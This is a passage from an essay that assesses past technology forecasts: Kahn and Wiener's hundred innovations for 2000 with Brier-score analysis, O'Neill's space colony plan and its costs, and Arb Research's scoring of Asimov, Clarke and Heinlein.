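If Yudkowsky is right, the true share is high and a dismissal is almost worthless as evidence. But a few failures prove only that the share is above zero. Aird argues that somebody looking for expert mistakes could have found four such cases almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. He also suspects that Ord and Yudkowsky found their examples this way, or took them from each other or a shared source.

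Some of Aird's readers thought he was too strict. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in a comment on the essay that selected cases are still informative if they come from a small group. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons each surprised almost everyone, then the next one has at least a 2% chance of doing the same. He is right that this sets a minimum, but 2% is far from "very often". Another reader doubted that these denials were more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and warned that a defender can always find a reason not to count a failed forecast.

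The readers also disputed individual cases. One pointed out that experts who say "remote" when they mean 10% mislead the public just as if they had estimated badly. Aird answered that asking for a number can correct poor communication but not a poor estimate. He had also argued that Rutherford's mistake was less surprising because the dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a solution. A reader replied, and Aird partly conceded, that this made technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his own scepticism to start the search.

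Aird's objection is stronger when secrecy caused the surprise. Yudkowsky notes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, but the American government had hidden its bomb project from nearly everyone, including Harry Truman while he was vice-president. The public's surprise in 1945 is therefore weak evidence of how well people forecast technologies that companies and universities develop in the open. Aird adds that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons programmes, so more people had thought of the possibility than one might infer from the headlines.

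Popular lists of failed denials do little to settle the matter. Ord refers to a long list of eminent scientists who thought flight was impossible or decades away. Aird checked the first and last quotations on a list that Yudkowsky cites. He found support for the first, but for the last he found mainly pages that repeated it without a source.

Wise's study is better evidence than these anecdotes because he compared predictions of change with predictions of continuity and did not look only for failures. His results suggest that predictions of continuity often failed and that expertise in a field did not make forecasters more accurate, which supports Ord's caution. They give just as little reason to believe people who predict change. However, Wise counted all predictions of continuity, whether or not a breakthrough was near, so his results cannot be used to calculate the share that Yudkowsky's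 argument requires.

Yudkowsky's explanation is more convincing than his claim that this happens "very often". Newcomb and Rutherford both reasoned from the tools they knew, and neither could have told from the problem's difficulty that a solution was close. The same ignorance should make people doubt confident predictions that something is about to arrive, like the three-month forecast that Wilbur Wright mocked. On the discussion site MetaFilter, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people had been predicting artificial intelligence within ten years since before the reader was born. Since 2022, however, cautious forecasts of AI have often underestimated it.

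### Popper's argument and Szilard's foresight

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this kind of ignorance is unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The argument for the second premise is that anyone who could state a future discovery today, with good grounds for believing it, would already have made it.

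Popper's point applies to the content of a discovery, and much less to whether somebody will make one or what its effects would be. A person can have good reason to expect cheaper batteries without knowing how chemists will make them. Sometimes an existing theory describes what researchers will find. Dmitri Mendeleev, for example, used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of elements nobody had yet isolated.

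Szilard seems at first to be a counterexample to Popper's claim, because he foresaw nuclear power and nuclear weapons five years before anyone discovered fission. A defender of Popper could say that Szilard was only applying existing knowledge, since Chadwick had already found the neutron. But both technologies also required fission, which nobody yet knew about. If the defender treats every successful forecast as an application of existing knowledge, no success could count against Popper's claim.

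A better defence of Popper is that Szilard's prediction was conditional. Szilard reasoned that if some element released more neutrons than it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He did not predict that uranium would do this, and his early candidate, beryllium, proved unsuitable. Popper explicitly allowed predictions of what would happen under certain conditions, so Szilard's foresight does not refute him.

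The examples of Szilard and Fermi count against the broader claim that forecasts are worthless whenever they depend on undiscovered facts. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, which was sensible even though he could not name the element that would sustain it. Fermi's 10% estimate also depended on measurements nobody had yet made. If a forecaster makes many such estimates, others can test whether they are well calibrated, which is a reply to sceptics who call such numbers meaningless.

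Szilard had read about atomic bombs in 1932, in Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914). Wells knew from research on radium that atoms contained enormous energy, and his story dates the crucial discovery to 1933. The date was a lucky guess, and he had no idea of the mechanism. In the novel, airmen drop the bombs by hand, and each one keeps exploding for weeks.

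## Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for the year 2000

Few forecasters before 1945 said how sure they were, so it is hard to tell whether they were overconfident. But in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Several people have since checked how many arrived.

### The book and the list

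Kahn was a physicist well known for his work on nuclear war strategy at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, where Wiener, a sociologist, was on the research staff. Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*, a review of their book, introduced the two men as "professional prophets". The book grew out of a request from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose Commission on the Year 2000 wanted a set of likely developments as a starting point for its discussions.

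Most of the book consists of scenarios, and Kahn and Wiener knew that any detailed scenario is improbable. Their main one, the "surprise-free projection", continued the trends of the 1960s and left out wars, revolutions and other upheavals. They wrote that such a projection could be the most likely of a thousand possible futures and still have much less than a 1% chance of coming true. Its omission of the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 therefore does little to discredit them.

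Kahn and Wiener were much bolder about the hundred innovations. Their essay in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the journal Daedalus, has nearly the same list and introduces it as a hundred areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur". The first 25 items are ones most people would call progress, such as better weather forecasts. The next 25 are more controversial, such as choosing the sex of unborn children. Kahn and Wiener included the last 50 because they found them interesting and wanted to show that anyone could produce such a list fairly easily.

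The list includes pocket telephones, home video recorders and cheap photocopies, but also programmed dreams, individual flying platforms and "nonharmful" ways of overindulging. An August 1967 newspaper report, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, mentioned pocket telephones and home computers alongside programmed dreams and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night. Kahn and Wiener had given the newspaper's readers no reason to think pocket telephones were more likely than artificial moons.

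### How Albright's panel marked the list

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to rate every item independently. They used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen
4. "Oops": a wrong prediction
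5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. By this standard, about 45 of the hundred were accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, lists the four forecasts with the best ratings and the four with the worst:

| Best ratings | Worst ratings |
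|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many applications of lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

Three of the four best forecasts come from the last fifty items, which Kahn and Wiener included partly to show how easy it was to make a long list. They seem to have had little idea which of their forecasts were the strongest.

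The scoring rule can produce odd results because the scale combines whether an innovation arrived with how impressive the prediction was. If seven judges rate a forecast "Okay" and the eighth says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although nearly all the judges agree it came true. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it has not happened. Muehlhauser acknowledges that averaging such ratings is technically improper, but guesses that another method would not have changed the overall result much.

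The judges also differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Some items are easier to satisfy than others because of how they combine their parts. "New airborne vehicles" covers hovercraft, aircraft that take off vertically, super-helicopters and giant supersonic jets. If any one of these is enough, the item was almost bound to come true. Another item combines permanent space stations, bases on the Moon and interplanetary travel. Astronauts had lived on space stations by 2000, but nobody had built a Moon base, so the item fails if all three are required.

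### Muehlhauser's case for overconfidence

Whether a success rate of 45% shows overconfidence depends on how many of the innovations Kahn and Wiener expected.

They wrote that for each item, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that people would achieve it before 2000. They added that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two readings of this:

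- Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to arrive.
- They agreed that 90–95 of the innovations had a "great likelihood" of arriving, which might mean a probability of anywhere from 65% to 90%.

Muehlhauser finds it hard to imagine that anyone expected nearly all of such a radical list to come true. But he prefers the reading on which they did, because of a second list in the book. It contains 25 "less likely but important possibilities", which the authors called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". An even-money bet has odds of 1 to 1. A factor of five either way gives a range from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or in probabilities:

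1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17% to 5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%

If all 25 possibilities were less likely than every innovation on the main list, each of those hundred innovations must have had a probability above 83%. That is consistent with expecting 90–95 of them to arrive.

This argument is not quite conclusive. Kahn and Wiener implied that they disagreed with five to ten of the hundred estimates, so they may have thought some of those innovations were no more likely than the most likely of the 25. They may also have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole. But they would have been overconfident even on the weaker reading. If 90 innovations each had a 65% chance, they should have expected at least 58 to arrive, and "very likely" never ordinarily means a chance as low as 45%.

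The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, shows what such confidence cost. Suppose that Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 of them arrived:

- Each of the 45 successes has a squared gap of 0.1² = 0.01, which adds up to 0.45.
- Each of the 55 failures has a squared gap of 0.9² = 0.81, which adds up to 44.55.

Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts have a total score of 45, or an average of 0.45, where lower is better. Assigning every forecast a 50% probability would score 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener's probabilities were all 83%, their average would improve to 0.39, and at 65% it would be 0.29, still worse than the 50% baseline.

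Muehlhauser compares this record with studies in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they said they were 90% sure, they were right 70–80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener did considerably worse, although Muehlhauser thinks long-term forecasts are probably harder to calibrate than answers to such questions.

If the hundred innovations had been independent and each had a 90% chance, the number of successes would have fallen between 84 and 96 about 95% of the time, so bad luck could hardly explain a result of 45. But the innovations were not independent, since a general slowdown in research would have delayed many of them at once. The failures may therefore mainly reflect one large mistake about the pace of innovation rather than 55 separate ones. Kahn and Wiener could still have allowed for such a slowdown by lowering all their probabilities.

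### Wording, baseline and intent

Muehlhauser urges caution about the result because many forecasts were too ambiguous to judge reliably, and because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same innovations. Without such a poll, we can't tell whether business computers seemed a daring forecast or an obvious one. This makes it difficult to judge Kahn and Wiener's skill, but it matters less for calibration, which compares their confidence only with what happened.

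Muehlhauser also considers whether Kahn and Wiener meant to predict anything. They described their book as a framework for speculation and denied that it was an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. He concludes that this denial applies to the large scenarios and not to the specific claims about technology. The phrase "almost certainly" in their Daedalus essay supports him, but the essay applies it to areas of innovation, and researchers could make progress on human hibernation without anybody being able to hibernate. The book's wording is harder to excuse, because it refers to achieving each innovation before 2000.

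Kahn and Wiener treated probabilities as betting odds that showed how confident they felt about a forecast, but warned that the odds did not show how much they knew about the subject. They distinguished confidence in a prediction from "the confidence we feel in our confidence". The distinction is reasonable, but it does not justify high probabilities. A forecaster who knows little about hibernation should usually give it a lower chance of arriving by a fixed date.

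### How much depends on the judge

Other people who marked the list counted fewer successes than Albright's panel. Rantanen (2007), a Finnish engineer and science journalist, thought that about 20 of the hundred innovations had happened by 2000. The writer of Power Line's *Annals of Inane Predictions* (2015), a post on an American political blog, recalled finding about a third of them right but could no longer locate the analysis. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance, the three counts produce very different Brier scores:

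| Judge | Share of the hundred that came true | Brier score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Albright's panel | about 45% | 0.45 |
| Power Line | about 33% | 0.54 |
| Rantanen | about 20% | 0.65 |

Judges who agree on the facts can still score a forecast differently, as happened with lasers. Albright's panel gave the laser forecast one of its four best ratings. Rantanen put it among the forecasts that had failed or remained unclear, because people used lasers less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted.

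None of these judges found that even half of the main list had clearly come true. It is therefore fairly clear that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, although the size of their error is uncertain.

Rantanen also reports results for two large Japanese forecasts, which Japan's Science and Technology Agency checked in 1996. By then, 26% of the 588 developments in a forecast from 1970–71 had happened, as had 21% of the 549 in a forecast from 1976. Kahn and Wiener's record compares well with these figures by Albright's count but looks ordinary by Rantanen's. The comparison is rough because the Japanese forecasters were predicting different things, possibly with later deadlines.

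### Why computing forecasts did better

Albright divided the innovations into nine fields, which the Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* lists as computers and communication, infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

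The gap between computing and the other forecasts is larger than the overall success rate of 45% suggests. If 20 of the hundred forecasts concerned computers and communication, that field's 80% success rate would account for 16 of the 45 successes, leaving 29 among the other 80 forecasts, or about 36%. At a stated confidence of 90%, the computing forecasts would have a good Brier score of 0.17 and the rest a poor one of 0.52. A forecaster who assigned 80% to the computing forecasts and 36% to the rest would have scored about 0.22 overall.

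Albright's explanation is that computing and communications technology was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment with the technology, learn it and contribute improvements, which kept the trend going. The best-known example is Moore's law, the electronics engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals.

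A fast trend also makes forecasts less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose an application will become practical once computing is 1,000 times cheaper, and the cost halves every two years. The application will arrive in about 20 years. If it actually needs computing to be 4,000 times cheaper, that takes two more halvings, so the forecast is only four years too early. With a technology whose cost falls by 3% a year, the same fourfold mistake would make the forecast about 45 years too early.

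Other evidence partly supports Albright. Fye (2013) examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than others, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. But methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Experts may therefore be good at judging whether something will happen even when they are poor at predicting when.

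Kahn and Wiener argued that large, gradual trends were easier to project than unique events. Their surprise-free projection put the world's population in 2000 at 6.4 billion, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is hard to apply because many trends look sustained until they stop. By 1967, aircraft had been getting faster for more than sixty years, so giant supersonic jets seemed a natural next step. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, but most travellers in 2000 still flew at roughly the speed of a 1960s jet. Albright's emphasis on cost would have helped, because supersonic flight was expensive and stayed so. However, he identified the useful trends after he knew which forecasts had succeeded. A fairer test would be to choose the promising trends in advance and check them decades later.

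### Too much change, except in electronics

The British economist John Kay reached a similar conclusion without a panel. In *The future is not what it used to be*, written in the late 1990s, he compared Kahn and Wiener's Daedalus essay with the world around him. He thought they had expected far too much change everywhere except in electronics, where they had expected too little.

Kay used transport as one of his examples. In 1939, people normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner. Thirty years later they could fly across in six hours, and thirty years after that the flight was essentially the same. Kahn and Wiener had also expected new sources of power for cars and power stations, but most cars still burned petrol and most electricity still came from fossil fuels. Kay argued that anyone who projected the earlier pace of change in transport, materials and medicines would have made the same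 mistake.

In electronics, Kay credited Kahn and Wiener with foreseeing instant banking, fax machines and pocket phones. He thought they had missed miniaturisation and had imagined people using terminals connected to a giant central computer instead of owning computers. Rantanen also says they failed to predict personal computers. Both criticisms are a little harsh, since the list includes home computers that would run the household and communicate with the outside world. But Kahn and Wiener also expected homes and businesses to pay for metered time on shared computers, so they probably underestimated how cheap computing would become.

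Kay concluded that electronics had misled people into exaggerating how fast the world was changing. He pointed out that American productivity had grown more slowly in the 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before. Kay (2004) repeated the argument in *Why the future is not quite what it used to be* and wrote that people who thought the pace of change was unprecedented were either ignorant of history or "fixated on IT".

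Albright's results support Kay's contrast between electronics and everything else, but scoring a list of predicted innovations is bound to make Kahn and Wiener look too optimistic. Each item predicts that something will happen, so the only possible error is that it doesn't. Scoring the items cannot reveal underestimates, which are developments that Kahn and Wiener left out or described too modestly. Kay found an underestimate in electronics because he looked beyond the list. He did not search other fields for omissions as thoroughly, so his evidence that Kahn and Wiener expected too much there is weaker than it seems.

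In the same year, Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, wrote in Daedalus that, where gadgets were concerned, the United States of 2000 would be more like that of 1967 than different. He thought that cars, aeroplanes, telephones and television had already set the framework of daily life. Kay's comparison largely supports this view. But Bell also expected computers to have vast effects, and imagined a national information system that people would use from home for shopping and library services.

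### Forecasts that came true late

Some of Kahn and Wiener's failures by 2000 have since come true, at least in part:

- They predicted recoverable boosters for economical space launches. SpaceX first reused the main booster of an orbital rocket in 2017.
- They predicted relatively effective control of appetite and weight. Kay wished that they had been right, and since 2021 doctors have had much more effective drugs for this.
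- They predicted that computers would help with translation, teaching and medical diagnosis, and serve to some degree as "a general intellectual collaborator". Computers did some of this work by 2000, but a general collaborator became widely available only with the chatbots of the 2020s.

These examples fit Muehlhauser's impression that futurists often judge correctly what is feasible but expect it too soon. They also give some support to the "Not Yet" rating on Albright's scale, which treats a late innovation less severely than an impossible one. But they are a small selection, and there is still no human hibernation or city lit by artificial moons. The success rate of a list like this can only rise with time, since innovations that have not arrived may still do so.

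## Gerard O'Neill's space colonies: a costed plan that was not carried out

Whereas Kahn and Wiener gave each of their innovations a single line, Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, worked out the dimensions, weight, price and earliest date of space colonies. O'Neill (1974) argued in *The Colonization of Space* that people could build comfortable, self-sufficient colonies within two decades, using only existing materials. He had started the calculations in 1969 as an exercise for introductory physics students, "almost as a joke", and began to take them seriously when the numbers came out right.

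### The 1974 proposal

O'Neill's first colony, Model 1, was a pair of cylinders with room for 10,000 people. Each cylinder was a kilometre long and had a radius of 100 metres. The cylinders would rotate to simulate gravity. In a cylinder of radius r that turns once every T seconds, a person standing on the inner wall feels an acceleration of 4π²r/T². With a radius of 100 metres and one turn every 21 seconds, this is about 9 metres per second squared, slightly less than the 9.8 on Earth.

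The colony would orbit near L5, a point equally far from the Earth and the Moon where an object can stay without drifting away. Model 1 would weigh 500,000 tons, which would be far too expensive to launch from Earth. O'Neill therefore wanted to take 98% of the material from the Moon, which has weak gravity and no air. He estimated that sending cargo to L5 from the Moon would take less than a twentieth of the energy needed to send it from Earth.

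O'Neill proposed launching the material with an electromagnetic track, now usually called a mass driver. Magnets would hold a small bucket above the track and accelerate it at 288 metres per second squared. The bucket would reach the Moon's escape velocity of about 2,400 metres per second after 10,000 metres (2,400² / (2 × 288)). It would then release its 9-kilogram load, slow down and return for another. If the track launched one load per second and ran a quarter of the time, it could send up about 400,000 tons in six years.

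O'Neill estimated that Model 1 would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme, and gave 1988 as its earliest possible date. Larger colonies could follow in 1996, 2002 and 2008, the last with room for up to 20 million people.

O'Neill's account of how the colony would pay for itself was weaker. He expected Model 1 to recover its cost in a year or two by making parts for Model 2 that rockets would otherwise have to bring from Earth. But this would save money only if someone had already decided to pay for Model 2.

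### The NASA study and the power satellites

In the summer of 1975, nineteen professors and a few students and volunteers spent ten weeks at Stanford University and NASA's nearby Ames Research Center designing a colony for the same number of people. Their aim, according to NASA's preface to the report, was "to construct a convincing picture" of permanent life in space. They did not estimate how likely it was. The report's chapter on costs, *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, has much higher figures than O'Neill's paper:

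| | O'Neill, 1974 | NASA study, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mass | 500,000 tons | 500,000-ton structure and 10-million-ton shield |
| Schedule | Ready in 1988 at the earliest | Ready 22 years after the start |
| Cost | $30.7 billion (1972 dollars) | $190.8 billion (1975 dollars) |
| Main source of income | Savings on freight | Electricity for Earth |

Inflation explains little of the difference between O'Neill's estimate and the NASA group's, since his comes to only about $40 billion in 1975 dollars. O'Neill had relied on a colony's air, soil and steel to stop cosmic rays, whereas the NASA group added a shield twenty times as heavy as the structure. Transport alone accounted for $114.3 billion of the group's total.

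Other estimates differed just as much. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 MIT study, estimated the cost at $64.5 billion before interest. O'Neill later favoured a smaller start, which *Space Solar Power Review* puts at $5–10 billion before construction of power satellites would begin. Differences in design explain part of this spread, but it is still hard to reconcile with PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976), which reports an accuracy of ±25% for most of the costs of O'Neill's concept. However, the survey treats the cost of building the colony itself as the least certain.

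Power satellites would let the colonies sell energy to Earth, where the oil crisis of 1973–74 had made it expensive. Colonists would use lunar material to build these huge solar power stations in orbit, and the stations would beam energy to the ground as microwaves. In the NASA study, commercial production begins in year 22 and annual income first exceeds annual costs in year 28.

Income that arrives so late is worth little at the start. At an interest rate of 10%, a dollar earned in year 28 has a present value of about 7 cents, and at 8% about 12 cents. The NASA group estimated that benefits over 70 years would be 1.02 times costs at 10%, and 1.5 times costs at 8%. At 10%, a cost overrun of just over 2% would have turned the programme into a loss. A faster version in the US Congress's *SPS Hearings* (1976), costing $178 billion over 14 years, had a benefit-to-cost ratio above 2.7 at 10%.

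### What happened to each assumption

As a prediction, the plan is right only if at least five claims are all true: launches would become cheap, people would mine the Moon, customers would buy power from space, governments would pay for decades, and thousands of people would want to move to the colonies.

The NASA group assumed that the Space Shuttle, then under development, would carry 30 tons to low Earth orbit for $440 per kilogram, or about $13 million a flight. O'Neill's 1977 book gave $10 million a flight. Actual prices were much higher, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on O'Neill. In 1981, commercial customers paid at least $38 million, a subsidised price, and a 1985 calculation put the full cost of a flight as high as $180 million. Adjusted for inflation, that is about seven times the NASA group's figure. The MIT design needed 4,106 launches from Earth,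 counting earlier programmes, but the Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years.

Prices for 2026 are less certain. 경향신문's *달에서 대포를?*, a Korean newspaper article about an American think-tank report, gives $200 per kilogram for SpaceX's Starship and implies at least $10,000 for other commercial rockets. It does not distinguish what customers pay for Starship from what SpaceX hopes to charge. The figure for other rockets is too high for SpaceX's Falcon 9, whose list price in the early 2020s came to roughly $3,000 per kilogram for a full load.

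| Launcher | Dollars per kg at the time | Roughly, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, as assumed in 1975 | $440 | $2,700 |
| Heavy freight rocket, as assumed in 1975 | $200 | $1,200 |
| Shuttle, highest 1985 estimate, carrying 30 tons | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| Falcon 9, early 2020s list price | $3,000 | $3,400 |
| Starship, 2026 figure | $200 | $200 |

Falcon 9 has therefore come close to the price that the NASA group expected from the Shuttle, about three decades late. Starship would be far cheaper than the plan required if customers could buy launches at $200 per kilogram. But the price of a launch can be much lower than its cost, as it was with the Shuttle in 1981. Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that SpaceX's launch business lost $542 million in one quarter of 2026. Some of that may be spending on development. Starship would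 also need to refuel in orbit to carry heavy freight as far as L5. It had not yet done so by July 2026, according to Vesti.bg's *„Те нямат семейства*.

Nobody has mined the Moon, and nobody has walked on it since 1972. NASA hopes to land astronauts there in 2028 and China by 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Pakistani, 2 Chinese astronauts return to Earth after China's first space mission* (2026). O'Neill's team built a prototype of the mass driver, and later experiments suggested that a track of only 160 metres would be long enough, according to Rambler's *Ученые предупредили об опасности лунных катапульт*. But no one has developed an industrial-scale version, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that a working one on the Moon was more than ten years away.

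Demand for power from space also fell short of expectations. The NASA group assumed that the electricity market would grow by 5% a year, which would multiply it more than elevenfold in fifty years. American electricity generation has only a little more than doubled since 1975. Energy prices fell in the early 1980s, and funding for research on space solar power dried up. AI computing may now be emerging as a new source of demand. In October 2026, Musk proposed using a lunar mass driver to launch satellites for AI computing, as The News International's *Elon Musk proposes Moon mass driver for Petawatt-scale AI compute* reports. These satellites would use their power in space instead of sending it to Earth.

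No government agreed to pay for the colonies. The NASA group's programme would have cost $18.4 billion in its most expensive year, almost six times NASA's 1975 budget. O'Neill's cheaper version would still have cost $5.1 billion a year.

Without a colony, nobody could find out how many people would want to settle in one. At the start of December 2026, ten people were living in orbit. Seven were on the International Space Station, whose crew Soniya names in *NASA's Expedition 75 crew focuses on health research*, and three were on China's Tiangong station, according to Xinhua's *Shenzhou-23, Shenzhou-24 astronauts complete in-orbit handover* (2026). People have lived on the International Space Station continuously for more than 26 years, according to NASA's *Expedition 74 Crew Reflects on Mission, Honors Teams on Earth* (2026), but each crew depends on supplies from Earth and goes home after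 a tour of duty.

These five mistakes were connected. Expensive launches and cheaper energy destroyed the financial case for power satellites, which left governments with little reason to pay for lunar mines or colonies.

### Possible, affordable and timely

O'Neill's paper combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether a colony is physically possible, whether anyone will pay for it, and when.

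O'Neill may well have been right that space colonies were technically possible. His structural calculations assumed steel no stronger than engineers could make in the 1920s, and rotation would certainly press people to the floor. The biology is less certain. The NASA group listed the long-term health of ordinary people in space and the behaviour of closed ecosystems as critical gaps in knowledge, and both questions remain largely open. When eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a large closed greenhouse in Arizona, from 1991 to 1993, the oxygen fell so low that staff had to pump in more.

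A possible project attracts money only if somebody values the result more than the alternatives. Power satellites did not strictly need colonies, because companies could have built them on Earth and launched them. *Sun Power*, a book by an engineer who led a Boeing team on the subject, puts the cost of one 5,000-megawatt satellite at $12 billion in 1979 dollars. The NASA group argued that building many of them would be cheaper with lunar material. But no one has bought even the first, so the plan's financial problem goes beyond the cost of housing 10,000 people in space.

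O'Neill based his dates on how fast crews could work. He calculated that Model 1 required each worker to put up 42 tons a year, a rate he compared with that of building large bridges. This is a reasonable way to estimate how long construction takes, but not when a legislature will vote for the money.

Timing also affects whether a project is affordable. The NASA group expected power satellites to compete with nuclear electricity at 1.41 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 9 cents in 2026 money. New solar farms on Earth often sell electricity for less than that, though only while the sun shines. Cheap launches in the 1980s would have helped power satellites compete with nuclear plants. Because launches became cheap forty years later, the satellites now also have to compete with solar panels on the ground.

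### The defence that it was only a proposal

O'Neill's wording supports the defence that he was making a proposal. He wrote that people could build colonies "if we so choose", called his dates the earliest possible, and described his design as proof that at least one workable plan existed. He noted that a graph of people leaving Earth in huge numbers was "not a prediction". He later told Omni that his ideas had given people a chance to think about the possibilities and that he had nothing to retract.

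This is a better defence than Kaempffert's complaint about vested interests, because anyone can check whether governments funded the plan. They did not, so the absence of a colony by 1988 is no evidence that O'Neill's engineering was wrong. But readers could easily overlook the funding condition. The Futurist magazine's introduction to O'Neill's *Space Colonies* (1976) announced that a colony "could be orbiting our world by 1990". It added that the colonists would pay off the cost by making power satellites, but did not mention who would have to provide the money first.

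The Shuttle's price is harder to excuse, since the United States did fund the Shuttle. A colony programme would have provided more traffic, but it is doubtful that this alone could have brought the price down to $13 million, because technicians needed months to prepare each Shuttle for its next flight. A defender could still argue that the Shuttle was expensive partly because it flew so rarely. If a launch system costs $1 billion a year to maintain, plus $20 million for each flight, then each flight costs $220 million at 5 flights a year but only $30 million at 100.

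Defenders can also argue, largely correctly, that launches did become cheap, only later than planned, but this supports just one of the five claims. Since launches became cheaper, companies have put thousands of communications satellites into orbit but have not built any colonies.

O'Neill gave no probabilities, but the Brier score for a claim held with 90% confidence shows how much depends on the reading:

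| Reading of the plan | Result by 2026 | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A colony is physically possible | Not refuted, but not demonstrated | None yet |
| With prompt funding, a colony could be ready by 1988 | Nobody provided the funding | None |
| Shuttle launches will cost about $440 per kg | False | 0.81 |
| Some rocket will eventually come close to that price | True, after inflation | 0.01 |
| 10,000 people will live in a colony by 1990 | False | 0.81 |

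The programmer Dan Luu, who has rated several futurists, thinks most of O'Neill's predictions are too distant to judge and the accuracy of the rest is very low. That is a fair assessment of O'Neill's dates, but it doesn't establish whether his colony would work.

A sympathetic reader in 1974 could have thought each of the five claims likely and still doubted that the colony would be built. If the reader gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones came true, the chance of all five was 0.8^5, or about 33%. Because the colony was not built, that forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.11.

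## Scoring famous futurists: Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil

O'Neill published one large plan, so a verdict on it depends mostly on how the reader interprets it. People who make dozens or hundreds of predictions should be easier to judge, because a few disputed cases hardly change the total. But two writers who reviewed such records in 2022 reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reported that three famous science fiction authors had been right a little under half the time, and thought this respectable. Luu, the programmer who rated O'Neill, found that none of the well-known futurists he could score was right more than 10% of the time.

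### How Arb Research marked three science fiction writers

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a common objection to such claims, asking how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future and warning against looking only at those who became famous for getting big things right.

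Karnofsky therefore commissioned a consultancy, Arb Research, to study Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they are often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. All three wrote a lot of nonfiction about the future but were famous for their stories, which reduces the bias Cowen warned about. Some bias may remain, because a writer whose imagined technology soon looked silly may be less likely to stay famous.

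Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Its staff searched them for predictions, partly by software and partly by hand, and dropped any that had nothing to do with technology. With the help of contractors, they recorded four things about each prediction:

- how many years ahead it looked
- whether it was right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss
- whether it concerned what technology could do, or how technology would interact with the economy or culture
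- how difficult it was, on a scale from 1 ("already generally known") to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off")

Karnofsky calculated each hit rate as the number of right predictions divided by the number that were either right or wrong:

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| What technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
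| Technology and the economy or culture | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Difficult (4 or 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, technical and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |
| Left out as ambiguous or a near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |

(The third row is the first row minus the second.)

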